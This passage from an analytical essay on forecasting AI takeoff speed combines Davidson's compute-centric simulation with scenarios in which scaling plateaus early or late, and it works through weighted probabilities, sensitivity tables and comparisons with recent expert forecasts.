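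Christiano estimated that, for computing problems people care about, about 10% of progress comes from big jumps and 90% from smooth improvement, measured in orders of magnitude. An idea can appear suddenly, but turning it into better performance takes money, engineering and further ideas. In a search for a new paradigm, unlike in most of the cases behind that estimate, the money and much of the engineering would already be there, so performance could improve sooner after the idea than usual.

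Christiano also thought that AI's revenue was evidence against a sudden takeoff. In an exchange with Byrnes, he supposed that people who expect a sudden takeoff think it will come when AI earns between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. If AI reached $100 billion a year without a sudden takeoff, that would rule out four of the six steps and leave a third of the original probability, so the odds should shift threefold towards slow takeoff. The frontier companies were probably near that level in late 2026.

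Byrnes rejected the premise. He doesn't regard language models as an early form of AGI, so he has no reason to expect their revenue to stay low. He thought they could become as important as the internet and then plateau. Christiano asked where the plateau would be, and why at $1 trillion a year rather than $10 trillion. Byrnes had no definite answer and said he could be wrong about the plateau. Growing revenue therefore makes a plateau below 20% less likely, but it gives little evidence about how suddenly a new method would go the rest of the way to AGI.

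### How likely a jump is

In 2023 Davidson gave about a 6% chance to a substantial jump in AI progress near human level, meaning that more than ten years of progress at the previous rate would happen at once. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing. He kept some probability on one because jumps do occur in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly found no argument that justified raising the probability of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though it treats the question as open.

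Even a small chance of a jump makes a very fast takeoff noticeably more likely. Davidson added about 10 percentage points to his probability of a takeoff of under a year, mostly because a jump could carry AI across a gap that would otherwise take years. The increase is larger than his 6%, so some of it presumably comes from smaller jumps. His 10th percentile for takeoff time fell from 0.8 years in the simulation to 0.3 years in his own forecast.

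A forecaster who expects a plateau needs to adjust these figures. In the summary, Davidson mentions the need for a new paradigm only as a possible bottleneck that would slow takeoff, and doesn't discuss how fast progress might be once someone finds one.

A plateau also makes the size of a jump ambiguous. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of past progress, and uses judgment to decide which past trend to extend. In the 12-year example, AI gained 15 percentage points a year before the plateau, so the final 50 points amount to a little over three years of progress. By Davidson's definition, that isn't a substantial jump. But over the 11 years before the finish, AI gained fewer than 3 points a year on average, so the final 50 points amount to 18 years of progress. Measured against the rate during the pause alone, when there was almost no progress, the jump would be larger still.

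The time from the new paradigm to AGI is easier to interpret. Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that a new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop and progress at the same rate. With 2 orders of magnitude left, that would take about two years. Byrnes expects zero to two years, and his critic expects roughly six months to a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of a decade. After a plateau above 20%, a reasonable estimate is therefore a median of about two years, with a 30% chance of less than one year and a 15% chance of more than five.

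After a plateau below 20%, the new method has to take AI from 20% to 100%, probably with less money and hardware. The median takeoff should then be closer to three years, about the same as Davidson's forecast. The chance of a takeoff of less than a year should still be around 30%, roughly twice what his simulation gives, because a method of the kind Byrnes describes would reach 100% quickly wherever the plateau was.

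### What society could do with the time

A pause of several years would give governments time to pass laws and workers time to move into jobs that AI couldn't do. Companies could fix the computer security flaws that existing AI had exposed. Other developers and countries could catch up with the leaders, which would make it harder for any one developer or country to gain a decisive advantage when the pause ended.

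At a plateau of 50%, all this would happen while AI was visibly changing the economy, so people would have strong reasons to prepare. At 10%, they might conclude that AI had been overrated, and the researchers and officials who worried about AGI could lose their funding during the years they had the most time to work.

Neither plateau guarantees that researchers will have experience with the kind of system that ends the pause. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* gives two safety benefits of a slow takeoff. There is more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. A steady 12-year takeoff would provide both benefits, but one with a nine-year pause might leave researchers a year or less to work with the new method.

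The more closely the new systems resembled the old, the more of the earlier work would still apply. If developers added the new method to language models, as Byrnes's critic expects, many existing tests and safeguards would carry over. Byrnes instead expects a system that keeps learning after training, so a test could show that it didn't understand something it would learn a week later. He wants researchers to prepare test procedures while the method still looks like a toy, because there may be no time once it looks useful. A developer that had a clear lead and kept its method secret could delay finishing the system to run more tests, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

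The two also disagree about who could build such a system, which affects the rules governments should write during the pause. If the first powerful version needs a huge cluster, officials who monitor large data centres could find out about it in time. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of people and organisations would have enough hardware, and that such monitoring would therefore be of little use.

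## Combining the cases into one forecast

A forecaster who doubts that scaling will reach AGI can estimate takeoff speed separately for each case, then take a weighted average. With the illustrative weights below, this raises the chance of a takeoff of more than 10 years from 15% to 23%. The chance of a takeoff of under a year rises only slightly, from 15% to 16.5%, and would fall with slightly different weights.

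### Inputs and models

Davidson's simulation allows for uncertainty about its inputs, such as the size of the effective compute gap and the growth of spending. This uncertainty is already large. In the medium scenario of his *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff lasts 5 years with best-guess inputs, 0.4 years with aggressive ones and 27 years with conservative ones. He suspects that he correlated the inputs too closely, which would make extreme results too common, but he also kept each input within a set range, which would make them too rare.

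But all 10,000 runs assume that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows and becomes AGI at some finite amount. They can vary the pace of progress and the amount of compute needed, but they don't cover the chance that current methods won't reach AGI however much compute they get.

An infinite compute requirement can represent failure in a forecast of AGI's date, but not in a forecast of takeoff speed. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post explaining the model, notes that a forecaster estimating the compute that AGI needs can put some probability on "no amount would be enough". When forecasting the date, that probability goes to "never". But the model has no new paradigm that could end the stall, so a run with an infinite requirement never finishes. Davidson's published percentiles leave out runs that don't finish by 2100, so the runs that come closest to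 representing a plateau have no effect on the result.

To include a plateau, a forecaster has to treat it as a separate case with its own estimate of takeoff length. To find the overall chance of an outcome, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each case by the chance of the outcome in that case, then adds the results. The forecaster should average the probabilities, not the lengths. If takeoff lasts 1 year in one case and 15 years in another, and the two are equally likely, the forecast is an even chance of each. Averaging the lengths would give 8 years, which matches neither case.

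### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 60% chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI, a 15% chance of an early plateau (beginning before AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks), and a 25% chance of a late plateau (beginning after that).

If scaling suffices, she can estimate the chances of a very short or very long takeoff from Davidson's simulation. A takeoff under 1 year has about a 15% chance, because the simulation's 10th and 20th percentiles are 0.8 and 1.2 years. A takeoff over 10 years also has about a 15% chance, because the 80th and 90th percentiles are 7.6 and 12.5 years.

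For an early plateau, she assumes a 50% chance that takeoff lasts under 1 year and a 5% chance that it lasts over 10. Both figures are guesses. The pause doesn't count towards takeoff in this case, and the new method may go from below 20% to 100% quickly.

For a late plateau, suppose takeoff consists of two years of progress with a pause partway through. Takeoff then can't last less than a year. It lasts more than 10 years if the pause lasts more than 8. Under Lindy's law, counting nine years since the transformer, the chance of that is 9/(9 + 8), or 53%.

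| Case | Weight | Chance of under 1 year | Chance of over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling suffices | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Early plateau | 15% | 50% | 5% |
| Late plateau | 25% | 0% | 53% |
| Combined | 100% | 16.5% | 23% |

The combined chance that takeoff lasts less than 1 year is 0.60 × 15% + 0.15 × 50%, or 16.5%. The chance that it lasts more than 10 years is 0.60 × 15% + 0.15 × 5% + 0.25 × 53%, or 23%. With the rest of each distribution filled in by rough interpolation, the median rises from 2.9 years to a little under 4, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to about 22.

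### When each tail grows

Let e be the share of the weight on failure that goes to an early plateau. In the example, e is 15/40, or 37.5%. If scaling fails, the chance of a takeoff in under 1 year is e × 50%. e must be more than 30% for this to exceed the 15% chance if scaling works.

The same comparison for the slow tail is e × 5% + (1 − e) × 53%, which is higher than 15% as long as e is less than about 79%. So doubt about scaling has three possible effects:

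- If less than 30% of the weight on failure goes to an early plateau, slow takeoffs become likelier and very fast ones less likely.
- Between 30% and 79%, both become likelier.
- Above 79%, very fast takeoffs become likelier and slow ones less likely.

How likely scaling is to fail doesn't affect these thresholds. It only determines how far the forecast moves.

| Scaling suffices | Early plateau | Late plateau | Under 1 year | Over 10 years |
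|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 16% | 19% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% | 16.5% | 23% |
| 40% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 17% | 27% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 9% | 30% |
| 60% | 8% | 32% | 13% | 26% |
| 60% | 32% | 8% | 25% | 15% |

In the first four rows, the weight on failure rises from zero to 60%, but the chance of a very fast takeoff rises by only about two percentage points. Moving weight between the two kinds of plateau has a much larger effect. In the last three rows, with scaling held at 60%, the chance of a takeoff under 1 year ranges from 9% to 25%.

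Doubt about scaling readily raises the chance of a slow takeoff, because a late plateau more than triples the chance that takeoff lasts longer than 10 years. Someone could doubt scaling without expecting more slow takeoffs only if they were fairly confident that a plateau would come early.

The 30% threshold is less secure, because it comes from dividing the 15% for scaling by an assumed 50% chance that an early plateau leads to a takeoff under 1 year. The threshold rises to 50% if that chance is only 30%, which seemed reasonable when we considered how quickly a new method might improve, and falls to 19% if the chance is 80%. It also falls, to about 22%, if a late plateau leaves a 5% chance of a takeoff under 1 year, which could happen if the pause lasted only a few months and progress was fast before and after it.

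The estimates from earlier sections produce a less sudden forecast than the example. Only 20% of the weight is on failure below the 20% mark. The median pause is about five years, with a 10% chance of more than 30, which implies roughly a 40% chance of more than eight. If a takeoff after an early plateau has a 30% chance of taking under 1 year and a 15% chance of taking over 10, and the weight on scaling stays at 60%, the combined chances are about 11% for under 1 year and 23% for over 10. On these numbers, doubt about scaling makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

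That is only partly reassuring, because a late plateau can still end suddenly. If 30% of late plateaus end with AGI less than a year after the new paradigm, then in the original example, longer takeoffs with such a sudden finish add 7.5 percentage points to the 16.5% chance of a takeoff under 1 year, for a total of 24%. The total is the more relevant figure for judging how long researchers will have to study the final kind of system.

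### What new evidence would do

A forecaster who sees AI pass 20% automation without stalling can rule out an early plateau. The weights then become 71% on scaling (60/85) and 29% on a late plateau. The chance of a takeoff under 1 year falls from 16.5% to about 11%, and the chance of one over 10 years rises from 23% to 26%. So continued progress can be evidence for a slower takeoff, though people usually take it as a sign of a fast one. Progress fast enough to suggest a small compute gap would still make a fast takeoff more likely, because it would raise the 15% chance of a takeoff under 1 year in the scaling case.

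A clear stall at, say, 10% would instead raise the chance of a takeoff in under 1 year towards 50%, or towards 30% on the more cautious estimate, even though AGI would look further away.

Nobody will see AI pass the threshold on a particular day. The share of work that AI could readily automate in late 2026 was probably between 2% and 30%, so a forecaster would have to shift the weights on the cases gradually as measurements improved.

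### If scaling suffices but the model is wrong

Davidson's model could fail even without a plateau. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he mentions a different model, which treats AI's ability as a single quantity and gives a takeoff of about 0.5 to 2 years. He objects that this model ignores how uneven AI's abilities are.

The objection seems right, but a forecaster might still give that model some weight. Suppose she takes 10 of the 60 percentage points assigned to scaling and gives them to that model, treating each doubling of takeoff time between 0.5 and 2 years as equally likely. The model then gives a 50% chance of a takeoff under 1 year and no chance of one over 10 years. The combined forecast becomes 20% for under 1 year and 21.5% for over 10 years. Doubt about this one assumption raises the chance of a takeoff under 1 year by more than all the doubt about scaling did in the original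 example.

No one can list every way a model could be wrong, so the weights will always leave something out. A forecaster can at least avoid giving all the weight for unknown errors to slow takeoffs, a tempting mistake because most obstacles that come to mind would cause delays.

### Takeoffs that don't finish by 2100

The example is inconsistent because Davidson's percentiles cover only runs that finish by 2100, while the 53% for a late plateau includes pauses of any length.

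Restricting the forecast to worlds that reach AGI by 2100 excludes slow takeoffs more often than fast ones. Suppose two worlds both reach 20% automation in 2060, and one takes 2 more years to reach AGI while the other takes 50. The slower takeoff ends in 2110, so the forecast leaves it out even though it is a possible future.

The condition excludes between 10% and 20% of Davidson's runs. Suppose it excludes 15%, and none of those would have had a takeoff under 1 year. The chance of a takeoff under 1 year is then about 13% among all runs, compared with 15% among the runs that meet the condition. The chance of one over 10 years is between 13% and 28% among all runs, depending on how many of the excluded runs had a long takeoff and how many hadn't started one by 2100. If half of the excluded runs had a long takeoff, that chance is about 20%.

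With those figures for the scaling case, the combined forecast becomes 15% for under 1 year and 26% for over 10 years. The scaling case alone gives 13% and 20%, so doubt about scaling still raises both probabilities after the correction.

The forecaster could instead apply the condition to every case. Suppose a late plateau begins in 2030 and the new method needs one year to reach AGI. AGI then arrives by 2100 only if the pause lasts less than 69 years, and Lindy's law gives an 11.5% chance that it lasts longer. Excluding these longer pauses lowers the chance that takeoff lasts more than 10 years after a late plateau from 53% to 47%, and the combined figure from 23% to about 21.5%.

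Either choice is defensible. Someone planning for AGI this century may not care about worlds where it never comes. Someone asking how long society will live with partly automated work should include them, because a takeoff still unfinished in 2100 could be the longest.

### Why variance is a poor summary

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is not a useful measure of how much doubt about scaling adds to the uncertainty in takeoff speed. Under Lindy's law, the mean wait and its variance are both infinite, so any weight on a late plateau makes the combined mean and variance infinite too.

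Capping the wait gives finite numbers, but they depend mostly on the cap. The table uses the nine-year median and counts any wait longer than the cap as equal to the cap.

| Cap on the wait | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 22 years | 30 years | 9 years |
| 1,000 years | 42 years | 124 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 years | 63 years | 418 years | 9 years |

Nobody has a good reason to prefer one of these caps for this purpose, and the choice doesn't affect the median or the 53% chance of waiting more than eight years.

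Variance would be misleading even if it were finite, because it gives very little weight to fast takeoffs. A 30-year takeoff is 27 years longer than a 3-year one, while a one-month takeoff is less than 3 years shorter. Once squared, the first difference counts about 86 times as much as the second. Yet the second could easily matter more to governments and safety researchers.

The variance can also grow while one tail shrinks. If all of the 40% probability of failure is assigned to a late plateau, the variance increases a great deal, but the chance of a takeoff in under 1 year falls from 15% to 9%. It is better to give the probability of each tail directly, along with a few percentiles.

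### Davidson's own adjustment

Davidson also thought his simulation gave too little weight to extreme outcomes. The table shows how many years it takes to go from 20% to 100% automation in the simulation and in the personal forecast from his Open Philanthropy summary.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
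| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

His forecast implies about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than 1 year and a 20% chance that it lasts more than 10. Both probabilities are higher than in the simulation, but the chance of a fast takeoff increased more, whereas in the worked example the chance of a slow one did.

His reasons are different too. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under 1 year, mostly to account for possible jumps, and lengthened takeoffs in general by about 30% to allow for practical delays. The two changes roughly cancel out at the median. Lengthening the simulation's 80th percentile by 30% gives 9.9 years, almost exactly his figure, but doing the same to the 90th gives 16 years, four fewer than his. He made the adjustments by eye and called his probabilities "massively in flux", so he probably didn't derive the extra four years precisely.

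Someone certain that scaling would be enough could still make all these changes, because jumps can happen within a paradigm and companies can be slow to adopt AI that works. Davidson does list the need for new paradigms, along with the need for good data, in his case for a slow takeoff, so doubt about scaling may have influenced his slow tail. But he doesn't say how much, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole change to that doubt.

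A reader of the full report pointed out that its chapter on the model's limitations lists only one uncertainty in favour of a fast takeoff, the possible jump. The reader asked whether people who didn't expect a jump should predict a slower takeoff than the model does. Davidson replied that his conclusions might be biased towards slow takeoff in other ways.

A forecaster could use Davidson's figures for the case in which scaling suffices, then add the two kinds of plateau. With the original weights, the chance of a takeoff lasting under 1 year is 0.60 × 25% + 0.15 × 50%, or 22.5%, and the chance of one lasting over 10 years is 26%. The more cautious estimates for plateaus give about 17% and 26%. But some of Davidson's allowance for jumps may already cover a sudden new paradigm, so these totals could count that possibility twice.

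His figures also make it harder for doubt about scaling to raise the chance of a fast takeoff. If the chance of a takeoff under 1 year is 25% when scaling works and 50% after an early plateau, doubt raises the overall chance only if an early plateau makes up more than half of the probability that scaling fails.

The worked example's 90th percentile is about 22 years, close to Davidson's 20, even though the reasons for the two figures are almost unrelated. Readers therefore can't tell much from the width of a published forecast about whether the forecaster doubts scaling, so the forecaster has to state this separately.

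### How recent forecasts treat failure

The forecasts and reviews from 2025 and 2026 include the possibility that progress will stall, but in forms that are hard to compare with a takeoff forecast.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records disagreement over whether AI's abilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. That describes expert opinion fairly, but a government preparing for the most likely cases still has to decide how much weight to give each.

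The Forecasting Research Institute publishes probabilities from surveys of experts and people with strong forecasting records. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date, assuming AGI arrives by then, was 2050. Treating these two medians as one person's forecast gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% later or never. Quoting only the 2050 date leaves out that last 20%, just as Davidson's percentiles leave out the runs that don't finish.

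The institute's figures also combine every reason for delay. An expert who expects AGI in 2060 might think that scaling will work, but slowly, or that it will fail in 2030 and finding a new paradigm will take another 29 years. Those two views imply very different takeoffs.

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, describes four routes to AI that surpasses large organisations of people: further scaling, paradigm shifts, AI that improves itself, and large groups of AI systems working together. Separating the routes is useful because it allows for a new paradigm that speeds up progress as well as one that restarts it after a stall. But the report is mainly about what happens after AGI, the point where Davidson's measure of takeoff stops. Genewein and colleagues think paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to predict, which is a reason to give them wide ranges in the forecast rather than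 leave them out.

Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND comes closest to the cases used here. It gives AGI dates for each camp, from scaling maximalists to people who think deep learning has fundamental limits. A forecaster could weight these camps to get a distribution of dates for AGI, but not a distribution of takeoff speeds. Suppose she moves from the most optimistic camp to the most sceptical, and her date for AGI moves from 2032 to 2055. If she thinks AI will reach 20% automation in 2028 either way, her forecast takeoff lengthens from 4 years to 27. If she instead comes to think AI will stall at 15% until somebody finds a new paradigm in 2054, her forecast takeoff shortens to a year or less.
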